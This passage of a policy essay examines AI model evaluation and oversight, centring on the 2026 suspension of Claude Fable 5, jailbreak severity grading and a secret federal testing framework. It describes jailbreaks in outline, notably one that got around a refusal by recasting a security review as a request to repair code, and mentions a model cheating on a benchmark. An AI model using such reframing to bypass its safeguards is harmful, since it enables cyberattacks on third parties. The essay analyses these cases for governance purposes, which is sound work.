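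The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) lists four situations in which an agency could act: the developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations; the outside evaluator was unqualified or not independent enough; the evaluator had too little time or access; or an assessment found that the models, with their safeguards on, pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models, or in extreme cases limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court and bar it from acting on its own opinion of the risk.

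This makes the burden of proof depend on why a result is unclear. If the evaluator had only three days, the developer is at fault and the agency can act. If the evaluator had months and still could not tell whether the model was dangerous, none of the four grounds would clearly apply, and the model could stay on sale. METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol shows that good evaluators can end up in that position.

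The proposal mainly addresses deployment. Developers would have to consider risks from internal use in their reports, but the listed remedies concern deployed models. An agency could use those remedies much more easily against Larch's public product than against the copy its engineers use.

By October Anthropic was promoting a narrower draft bill to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block it, and no other part of the government could suspend a model. *The FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, also uses a figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but it would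 let the commerce secretary issue the order and defend it later. Bullock considers Anthropic's draft weaker. Anthropic has its own reasons to want a judge involved, since the administration had banned it from the Pentagon and forced it to suspend its most advanced models. That self-interest does not make the safeguard a bad one, and Anthropic's competitors might want it too.

### What people would still disagree about

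Castro and Hatheway could accept much of each other's case if they specified which question they were answering. If the goal is preparedness, both could support a well-funded public laboratory that warns defenders, though Hatheway would want it more independent than CAISI. If the goal is to check claims, Castro's objections to pre-approval would not rule out institutes that publish their findings without delaying a release. An argument about approving products settles little about how developers should run research models they never sell.

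Even when everyone is discussing the same deployment decision, a real disagreement remains over who should bear the consequences of uncertainty. Suppose they all agree to judge whether Larch's public product will cause more than five additional hospital break-ins in a year. The best estimate is three, but it could be 30 if attackers share a reliable jailbreak, and no test can rule that out before release. Delaying the release would hurt the developer and its customers, while going ahead would put the risk on hospitals and patients who had no part in the decision.

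People also disagree about whether officials would use a veto fairly. A record of past decisions might change their minds, but more testing of Larch would not. Castro's prediction would look weaker if a regulator had to publish its reasons and treated rival companies alike for several years, and stronger if the companies it refused were the ones the president had quarreled with.

The best default probably depends on whether the developer can undo the release. Larch's developer can withdraw a product that runs on its own computers, so a government could let the release go ahead after a short deadline and keep an emergency power to stop it. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so if the developer plans to publish them, the case for making it prove its claim first is much stronger. Castro could still reply that a foreign developer may publish similar weights the following month.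 That would reduce the benefit of delaying Larch, but hospitals would still have had another month to repair their networks.

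## The Claude Fable 5 suspension and the unpublished US framework

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after weeks of testing by its own staff, outside firms and two governments. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used an emergency power under export control law to restrict the model, and Anthropic switched it off for every customer. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June without having told the public what standard the model had failed or how it now met that standard.

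### What testers looked for before the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations that defend important software. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen for risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. When they detect one, a weaker model answers instead, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains.

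Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on launch day, concluded that breaking the hacking safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The company had offered outsiders rewards for finding flaws, and they found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of attempts, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*.

UK AISI made more progress. Within hours it found a jailbreak that worked in a single exchange, and within days it extended this to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, takes these details from the system card. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it evidently did not count this result as one.

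These tests measured how much effort it took to break the safeguards and how much a successful attacker could then do. They were not meant to rule out narrow jailbreaks. CyberScoop noted at the launch that Anthropic had not said whether testers had found any partial jailbreaks.

### From launch to suspension and back

Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon reported finding a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that this report led to the government's action.

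Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter required the company to have a licence to give any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world, "until further notice". The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and disabled both models for everyone that day because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

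On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to make Mythos 5 available again to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his letter said Anthropic had made "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, but reserved the right to change the list or the restrictions. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the letter did not extend the exemption to Fable. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available worldwide from 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected American organisations.

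Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government more early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to help write a voluntary industry-wide standard. Anthropic describes these promises as commitments and says it proposed some of them itself, so it is unclear which ones the government required.

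### The government's account

Lutnick's letter gave a reason largely unrelated to the earlier tests. He warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Freifeld, a Reuters reporter who saw a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military intelligence uses he meant, and that the restriction applied to people from every foreign country. Separately, the administration described a jailbreak that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported.

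In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the fullest official explanation. He told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

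Export controls depend on who will receive a technology and what they will use it for. Testing whether Fable's filter works cannot show whether a foreign intelligence officer has an account, which would take a separate check of customers' identities. The legal basis for the suspension was also doubtful. The Harvard essay argues that someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply has probably not received an export, because they never see the model's weights or source code. Commerce could counter that foreign developers can train a copy of the model on a large number of its replies. A company filed a lawsuit over the question on 23 June.

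Several other important claims depend on one side's word or on unnamed sources. Some come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bove (2026) repeats one from Politico in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

| Claim | Source | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The government approved Fable before its release | An unnamed person close to Anthropic, quoted by Freifeld | Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentions joint testing but not approval |
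| Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily | Politico, cited by Bove | The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously to the reported jailbreak |
| The government gave Anthropic only spoken evidence | Anthropic | Anthropic had also seen a report that it believed was the basis for the directive |
| Weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities | Anthropic, from its own tests | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company's position |
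| CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic | The administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments |

The claim about CAISI is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony. If CAISI thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, its assessment seems a weak reason to suspend the model. But CAISI may have reached that view only after studying Amazon's report, or officials may have relied on other evidence about foreign users. A short public summary of the assessment would have settled the question.

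An outside security expert supported Anthropic's description of the jailbreak. Willison (2026) quotes her account, in which Fable refused to review code for security problems but helped when the researchers asked it to repair the code. They then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into a demonstration of the flaws. Many programmers pay for help repairing code, so the behaviour is difficult to block without making the product worse.

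### What standard could explain both decisions?

Anthropic thought the government had treated one narrow jailbreak as enough reason to recall a model. It said that applying this standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is probably right. In April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in only six hours, according to CNAS, and the model was publicly available in June.

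But the government never publicly adopted that standard, and Anthropic may have misunderstood its reasons. Several other standards are possible.

| Possible standard | Does it explain the suspension? | Does it explain Fable's return? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop any model with a known jailbreak | Yes, for Fable | No, because the new classifier targets one technique and others are likely to exist |
| Stop a model if a jailbreak gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere | Not if Anthropic's tests are right | Yes |
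| Stop a model if foreign military intelligence might use it | Perhaps, although the order covered all foreigners | No, unless officials trusted the safeguards, because Fable returned worldwide |
| Pause a very capable model while officials check a credible report | Yes, for Fable | Yes, if they found that the risk was small or that Anthropic had fixed it |
| Stop a model if its developer does not cooperate | Yes, on the administration's account | Yes, because Anthropic made new commitments |

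A standard based on jailbreaks doesn't explain why the government suspended Mythos 5 together with Fable 5 and then let Mythos return first. Mythos lacked Fable's filter, so a way around that filter revealed nothing new about Mythos, which was already restricted to vetted users. The government's decisions make more sense if officials judged Mythos by who could use it and Fable by how well its safeguards worked. Both standards would be reasonable, and Lutnick could have stated them without disclosing anything sensitive.

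A standard based on cooperation fits the events well, but it concerns the company rather than the model. If officials applied it, Anthropic's thousands of hours of testing could never have shown that Fable was acceptable. A rival with a more dangerous model and better relations with the White House might have stayed on the market. The administration had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist in a dispute over military uses of its models, so it had particular reason to show that it was judging the model.

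On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had relied on, whether other available models had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked what would end the restriction and who would decide. A developer would need the same information to predict whether its own model might be restricted next.

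### The case for a temporary pause

The government had good reasons to be cautious on 12 June. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable has the same ability, and only its safeguards keep the public from using it. If the safeguards had failed badly, an attacker could have done serious damage before Anthropic noticed.

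Officials also could not assume that a minor jailbreak would stay minor. UK AISI had extended a jailbreak from a single exchange to long tasks within days, and in 2025 CAISI staff had at first dismissed two flaws in an OpenAI product that they later turned into a working attack. Anthropic, which assured officials that this bypass was harmless, would lose money if they disagreed. Because Fable ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, the government could lift a suspension later, but any harm caused by waiting might be permanent.

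Suppose officials needed four days to check Amazon's report and thought there was a 2 percent chance that an attacker would do $10 billion of damage in that time if Fable stayed available. The expected damage would be $200 million. If a suspension cost customers and defenders $10 million a day, four days would cost $40 million, so the pause would be worthwhile.

If the checks then showed that weaker models could do the same things, officials might lower their estimate of the chance of such an attack over the next two weeks to 0.1 percent. The expected damage would fall to $10 million, while 14 more days of suspension would cost $140 million. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a reason that justifies pausing a model may not justify keeping it off the market for 18 days. Officials could defend the longer suspension if the checks took longer or left serious doubts, or if they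 thought Fable needed the new classifier to be safe.

A suspension also creates security risks. Defenders lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software, and Axios reported that the loss had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. A rule could account for the risks of both a jailbreak and a suspension. It might let the government suspend a highly capable model for seven days after a credible report of a jailbreak, and require it to restore access unless testing showed that the jailbreak gave attackers a serious new ability. The rule would also need to give the developer a hearing if officials wanted more time.

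### Grading a jailbreak

Such a rule would need a way to distinguish serious jailbreaks from minor ones. When the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first and governments had none for when to act. It then published a draft scale from CJS-0, for a finding of no real concern, to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic bases the level on four questions:

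- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily can attackers find out about it?

If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before anyone else would have been serious. Today the same output would score CJS-0, because ordinary scanners can detect the flaw.

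The Amazon jailbreak would probably also score zero if Anthropic's tests of it are correct. There is reason to be wary when a company designs a scale on which its own controversial case looks harmless. Like other comparisons with competitors' models, the scale can also let total risk grow. But because Anthropic published its scoring rules, critics can object to a particular rule and propose a better one. The draft also lets evaluators raise the final level above the calculated score but not lower it.

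CNAS proposes a similar scale but would have CAISI and the National Security Agency do the grading. The two agencies would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and match the response to the danger. Responses would range from repairing the flaw or checking users' identities to cutting off public access. This process would have let officials investigate Amazon's report independently, and it would have been fairer to Anthropic because its competitors' models would have been tested too.

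Even a company's own view of what to block can change quickly. The system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, describes safeguards that match Fable's except that they permit work on vulnerabilities in source code. The difference may be sensible, because Opus 5 is considerably worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. But it also means that officials cannot hold every developer to the same standard just by checking whether each model follows its developer's rules.

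### Licensing in disguise

In July the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the government had created "a licensing system in disguise". President Trump's June order had ruled out mandatory licences under its testing provisions, but companies now know that if they release a model without satisfying officials, the government may use another power to take it off the market.

Cato opposes drug-style approval for AI but considers the informal system worse in some ways. An approval agency created by Congress would have to give technical reasons tied to specific risks, publish them and allow appeals. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private, without knowing what would satisfy the government. Cato wants Congress to set clear rules that cover only significant risks and that limit what officials can do.

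Kessler's testimony supports part of this argument, because it shows that the process in the June order is not entirely voluntary. A congressman asked Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the process.

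The disguised licence also serves companies poorly. An ordinary licence takes time to obtain but then gives its holder some assurance. Anthropic's model was suspended three days after launch even though, if Reuters' unnamed source is right, the company had obtained the government's approval.

Cato goes too far when it says the episode shows that companies will probably face retaliation if they refuse testing, because Anthropic had not refused. It had worked with the government before the launch, and officials say they acted because of what they learned afterwards. Export controls also existed before the June order, so ending the voluntary tests would not remove the government's power to suspend a model. The episode does show that taking part in the tests did not protect Anthropic, and that nobody outside the government could tell what would have protected it.

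The administration could have answered some of this criticism in August, when its framework for voluntary testing was due.

### The framework that only some companies have seen

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The June order classifies the hacking benchmark and its threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*).

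The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that companies the White House had not invited were left guessing.

Most public information about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop*. They said the framework covers closed models, meaning those whose weights are not published, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Officials from several offices would carry out the review. During the 30 days before release, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed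 logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible.

These definitions would leave Larch's developer unsure whether to take part. If a competitor's model breaks into 90 percent of the practice networks and Larch breaks into 80 percent, Larch may no longer be state of the art, but it is as dangerous to hospitals as before. The classified threshold might settle the question for a developer that officials choose to tell, but a smaller company outside the meetings would have to ask.

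If Larch's developer published the weights, the framework apparently would not cover the model. The White House may want to avoid burdening open-source developers or giving their Chinese competitors an advantage. But defenders would need early warning of an open version of Larch even more than of the closed product, because nobody could filter or recall the open version. The exclusion therefore fits badly with the June order's aim of helping defenders prepare.

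Asking for nearly finished models lets officials test the safeguards that customers will get, but it leaves the developer little time to fix any problems they find. Officials will also miss problems with research models that the company never plans to release. If several offices take part in the review, the framework needs to specify which one decides when they disagree. Axios' sources did not say whether it does.

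### What secrecy can protect

The White House has not given a clear reason for keeping the framework private. There are good reasons to keep some parts of an evaluation secret. Developers could train a model on published test questions and improve its score without making it safer, and detailed hacking tasks could help criminals. But each reason applies more strongly to some parts of a testing regime than to others.

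| Part of the regime | Could publishing it help a developer game the test? | Could it help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and answers | Yes, a developer could train on them | Yes |
| Exact threshold | Yes, a developer could aim just below it | Slightly, by suggesting which abilities worry officials |
| Criteria for judging a result | Somewhat, if they are very specific | Rarely, if the wording is general |
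| Scope: which models are covered | Slightly, a developer could change a product to avoid the rules | No |
| Purpose, deadlines, who decides and how to appeal | No | No |

Officials could announce that they examine whether a model with its safeguards on would give an unskilled attacker serious new abilities, and keep the practice networks classified. A driving examiner can likewise publish the faults that will fail a candidate and keep the route secret. Anthropic's draft scale also explains how to grade a jailbreak without providing one.

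The worry that companies will game this framework is a particularly weak reason for hiding it, because the companies best placed to game it have already read it. Outside researchers, who might notice a flaw in the criteria, have not seen it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework.

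Some criteria might reveal sensitive information. Publishing a rule about models that can attack a certain kind of power station, for example, would suggest that those stations were vulnerable. Officials could put such details in a classified annex and publish the rest. Published criteria might also soon be out of date, but officials could revise them and date each version, as companies already do with their safety policies.

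Anthropic faced a smaller version of the same choice when it launched Fable. It had added safeguards that made the model less helpful to people building rival advanced models, without telling users when this happened. The company expected them to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Its reason for hiding them had some merit. People can test a visible safeguard until they find a way round it, so a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests.

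Users objected strongly, and within 48 hours Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to tell users whenever the safeguards took effect. thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that hidden limits make far more people suspicious than they affect, so a visible safeguard could be less disruptive even if it blocked ten times as many requests. Anthropic accepted more false alarms to be open about the safeguards, but it did not have to publish how its classifiers worked.

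The framework was still private on 10 September, when CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish review results or even disclose that a review had taken place. OpenAI's Sam Altman had voluntarily disclosed that the company submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology asked the White House to release the framework.

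It was also unclear whether foreign governments could be among the "trusted partners" that get early access. This matters for the quality of testing, since British evaluators had found a significant way round Fable's safeguards before its launch. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the British evaluators early access. They could still examine it later, but as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out, that would be too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

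At the end of September the White House did publish a different document, an accord in which six companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators still have no uniform set of rules to follow. A company can therefore keep its promise to work with an evaluator even if nobody has agreed what the evaluator should find out.

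## Reporting results so that the public can judge them

Six days after Axios reported that the White House would not publish its testing framework, the Cato Institute published an argument that a secret framework defeats the purpose of testing. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, starts from why anyone wants AI models evaluated at all. Whether people favour a strict regime or a lax one, he writes, they expect it to build some trust that models are safe enough to deploy. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

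1. The objective of an evaluation regime is to quell concerns that models might be unsafe to deploy or operate.
2. Evaluators do this by giving a second opinion on the developer's safety claims. They tell the public either that the claims are reasonably sound, or that the developer missed a critical flaw or used a faulty process.
3. Outsiders can rely on that opinion only if they can check who gave it, what criteria the evaluators used and whether their assumptions were sound.
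4. Under the White House framework, outsiders can check none of this, so people who worry about AI get no real assurance.

Londoño concludes that a framework like this is worse than none. He accepts that officials should hide details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but he sees no reason to hide the criteria or the definitions of terms such as "covered model" and "state of the art".

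### Reassurance and reliable answers

The point about checking is the strongest part of the argument. Suppose officials announce that Larch has passed a secret test. The announcement may reassure a hospital manager who trusts the government, but it won't reassure one who suspects that Larch's developer has friends in the White House, because officials would have said the same thing if she were right. Londoño makes the same point about refusals. When the government restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, outsiders could not tell whether it had found a danger or was retaliating against the company.

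His account of what evaluation is for is too broad. The June executive order mainly aims to warn defenders, and a classified test can do that even if nobody trusts it. Patients are safer once a software maker repairs a flaw, even if they never hear about the test that revealed it. Secrecy does more damage when officials or companies invite the public to rely on a result. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a mild invitation of this kind when he praised the review of Astra, but readers could not know what the reviewers had looked for.

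The argument is also too narrow in one respect. Londoño wants to settle concerns about operating models as well as deploying them, but a second opinion on a developer's claims covers only those claims. If Larch's developer had published nothing about the copy its engineers use, evaluators checking its claims would have had no reason to look at that copy unless somebody asked them to.

The word "quell" is a bigger problem, because finding out whether a concern is justified sometimes makes people more worried, and an agency whose job is to reduce worry has a motive to avoid finding out. In the earlier example, 10 of the 100 models were unsafe. An agency that cleared all 100 without testing them would reassure the public about every one. An agency that used the 90 percent accurate test would raise 18 alarms, half of them false, and would often be in the news. If ministers judged the two agencies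 by opinion polls, the first would look better until one of the unsafe models hurt somebody. An agency could also reassure the public without lying, by choosing easy tests, stopping them early or delaying bad news.

Londoño clearly doesn't want that, since his second voice can say no. His objective would be sounder if he stated it as letting people find out how worried they should be.

A regime should aim for a reliable answer about safety and treat trust as a by-product, because people gain from trusting a product only if it deserves their trust. Trust still matters, since hospitals that distrust every AI product will go without tools that could repair their networks, and a frightened public may support bans that do more harm than good. But reliable testing does not produce trust automatically, because an agency that kept its excellent tests secret could not show that it deserved trust.

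### What banks learned from publishing stress tests

In banking, public confidence can reasonably be part of the objective. A bank lends out most of its depositors' money, so even a sound bank can fail if enough of them ask for it back at once, and calming them makes the bank safer. Public confidence doesn't make Larch safer, because its filter fails equally often whether or not people trust it.

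The history of bank stress tests helps show what makes an official verdict believable. In 2009, during the financial crisis, US regulators estimated how much the country's 19 largest bank groups would lose in a deeper recession. They explained their method before releasing the results, published each bank's estimated losses, and told ten of the banks to raise about $75 billion in total. Investors became more confident, and the banks raised most of the money privately. Disclosure was probably only part of the reason, because the Treasury had also promised capital to any bank that could not raise it elsewhere.

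European supervisors tested 91 banks in 2010 and failed seven. The tests largely left out losses on government bonds that banks planned to hold until repayment, although many investors feared those losses most. Ireland's two biggest banks passed in July, but by November Ireland was asking for an international rescue, in large part because of its banks.

The supervisors published far more data the following year, including each bank's holdings of government bonds. Analysts could use the data to redo the calculation with harsher assumptions and reach their own conclusions. The official results could still be wrong, as when the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed that year's test and needed a rescue three months later.

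AI evaluators could offer readers the same opportunity. METR did so when it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of scoring its cheating, so a reader who disagreed with METR's usual rule could use another figure. Nobody outside the government could do this if it announced only that Sol had passed. The comparison with banks is weaker for the underlying data, because a full record of a successful hacking test might help a criminal in a way that a list of a bank's bond holdings would not.

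### What people want from testing

Americans consistently tell pollsters that they want AI testing. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) polled 1,601 California adults in summer 2025. Overall, respondents thought the government should require companies to test their most advanced systems for safety and to provide a detailed plan for preventing harm. They also wanted industry to help write the safety guidelines.

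Verasight (2026) polled 1,690 adults nationwide on 18 and 19 June 2026. It found that 81 percent supported giving the federal government power to block the release of risky AI systems, but only 30 percent trusted the government more than developers such as Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe. The other 70 percent may include people who trusted both equally or neither, as well as those who trusted developers more. The government was keeping Fable off the market at the time, which may have affected the answers.

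The same poll found 89 percent support for making companies publish safety test results. That fits the other two figures, because people who doubt both the company and the government have good reason to want to see the evidence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that people tended not to expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly by themselves and wanted companies and government to share the job.

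These figures depend on how the questions are worded. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that support for oversight ranged from 78 percent to 59 percent depending on how it was described. The least popular description was national-security testing of the most capable models, which is also the closest to what the June order set up. Asked to choose between required and voluntary review, 65 percent of voters chose required and 22 percent chose voluntary, according to the group's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026).

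Even pollsters can describe a result more broadly than their question justifies. Verasight said in a press release that 89 percent wanted companies to disclose the results of "all internal safety testing". The question, as given in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), was only about safety testing of companies' "most powerful AI systems".

### What people read into an official verdict

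Polls on whether people want testing are weak evidence of what they would think a pass means. The evidence from drugs is better, because Americans have bought officially approved drugs for decades.

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two physicians who studied how patients understand medical evidence, ran a randomised trial over the internet. It had 2,944 participants, according to HealthDay's *Many Mistakenly Believe FDA OKs Only Safe, Effective Drugs*. American Medical News (2011) reported that 39 percent believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs and 25 percent believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects. Both beliefs are wrong, because the FDA approves some drugs with modest benefits, and some with serious side effects if it judges that the benefits outweigh them.

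Schwartz and Woloshin also tested a remedy by asking people to choose between a drug that reduced heart attacks and one known only to improve cholesterol. When people first read a 23-word explanation of a drug's benefits and unknowns, 12 percent more chose the drug that reduced heart attacks. Cholesterol is a surrogate endpoint, like the shrinking tumours in cancer trials. A model's score on a practice network similarly stands in for a real attack, and readers who haven't been warned may treat the two as equivalent.

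Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* concludes that neutral versions of the explanations worked as well as versions that gave advice. AI evaluators could therefore probably describe the limits of a test without recommending for or against the product. Many of them would be reluctant to make such a recommendation.

The trial is 15 years old and concerned hypothetical choices between medicines, so its percentages do not apply to AI. People would probably err in the same direction about AI, though, because they know much less about testing AI than about testing drugs and so are less able to correct a false impression. The trial also suggests that transparency is not enough, since many people misunderstood what approval meant even though the FDA publishes a good deal about how and why it approves drugs.

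A single official word can add to the confusion. Under a 2012 law, the FDA can designate a drug a "breakthrough" if it treats a serious or life-threatening condition and preliminary evidence suggests that it may be substantially better than existing treatments. In everyday speech, a breakthrough is a major or definitive advance. Medical Xpress (2015) reported research showing that words like "breakthrough" and "promising" significantly affected how the public saw a new drug. People took the FDA's decision that a drug deserved faster attention as a judgment about whether it worked.

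American rules on medical devices have a similar gap. Many devices reach the market through *clearance*, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Manufacturers can often do this without a new trial in patients. Federal rules forbid them from presenting clearance as official approval, which suggests that customers don't reliably tell the two apart.

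AI developers already make a comparison similar to the one used in device clearance. A company that releases a model because it adds little risk beyond that of models already on sale has shown something like substantial equivalence. If an official body endorsed that finding and called the model "cleared", customers might well assume that someone had judged the model's total risk to be low. But after ten such releases the total could be high, as the hospital break-ins showed. UK AISI has long said that it does not designate systems as "safe". Other evaluators could also avoid that word, and avoid using "passed" or "approved" on their own.

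### Who pays for the second opinion

People can't easily judge safety evaluations from experience, as they often can a restaurant guide, because most people who use a badly tested model will never be attacked through it, or won't know if they are. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmark scores as stand-ins for qualities that consumers cannot assess directly. An evaluator that is too lenient with its clients could therefore keep its good reputation for years.

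Most evaluators depend on developers for contracts and access, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work. These cover access to models, payment that depends on the outcome, and when evaluators should step aside because of a conflict of interest.

Paying evaluators from a common pool funded by companies and governments, as has been proposed, would make them less financially dependent on the companies they evaluate, but would not by itself secure their access to models. If Larch's developer can refuse to admit an evaluator who embarrassed it last time, the evaluator still risks losing access by publishing a critical report. A pool would work better if its managers also assigned evaluators to companies, and if a company could object only for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest. According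 to Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 researchers and evaluators have suggested giving several groups access to the same model. This would make it harder for one lenient report to go unnoticed. Caroline Siegel Singh wants evaluators to share their work so that others can judge its quality.

People also move between the two sides. The Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, by Ziosi and her co-authors, recommends ways for governments to verify companies' claims. One member of its writing group now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI. The report discloses this next to the list of names and adds that both completed their work before they moved. Banning such moves would shrink a field that already has few experts, so disclosure is probably the best available answer, because it lets readers decide how much the moves matter to them.

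### The halt to CAISI's reports

Until the summer of 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was the closest thing the United States had to a public second opinion on AI models. As a civilian agency, it could share its findings with the public and other researchers. In June, about a week after President Trump signed the executive order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the order. This account comes from unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The centre continued to test models internally.

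It was the second time in two months that information had disappeared. In May the Commerce Department's announcement of the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI was gone from its website within a week, without explanation, as CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported. The Journal's sources later said that White House officials had ordered it taken down until the executive order was ready.

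In November, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, though the White House had finished its voluntary framework at the start of August. A short pause while officials reorganised the work would have been easy to defend, but members of Congress had been asking for an explanation since August. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, according to the Journal's sources, while OpenAI was urging the administration to preserve the centre's role.

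The centre still publishes some material. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI, and "uplift" usually means the extra ability that people gain by using it. Guidance on methods can help other evaluators do better work, but a hospital manager cannot learn anything from it about a particular model.

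The dispute over Fable shows the problem with the halt most clearly. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Because the centre published nothing, outsiders have only Anthropic's account of what it found.

None of this shows that the centre's unpublished findings were alarming. An agency that can choose when to publish may stay silent because it is hiding bad news, protecting a secret or short of staff. Congress could remove much of the doubt by requiring a brief statement on every completed evaluation by a fixed date, with a classified annex where necessary. Readers could then treat a missing statement as a breach of the rules.

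ABC News contrasts the secrecy around AI with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyses the data and shares it with the public. The agency tells buyers which car it tested and how the car performed, and an AI institute could do the same for models. But the institute would have to withhold more detail, because the details of a model's test results, unlike crash data, could help someone cause harm.

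Officials have been reluctant to release even general information about the AI testing framework. The Office of the National Cyber Director declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Separating the standard-setter from the assessor

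In October the Federation of American Scientists pointed out another weakness in the June order. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard for a covered model and also makes the final decision on whether a model meets it, and nobody outside the process can catch a mistake.

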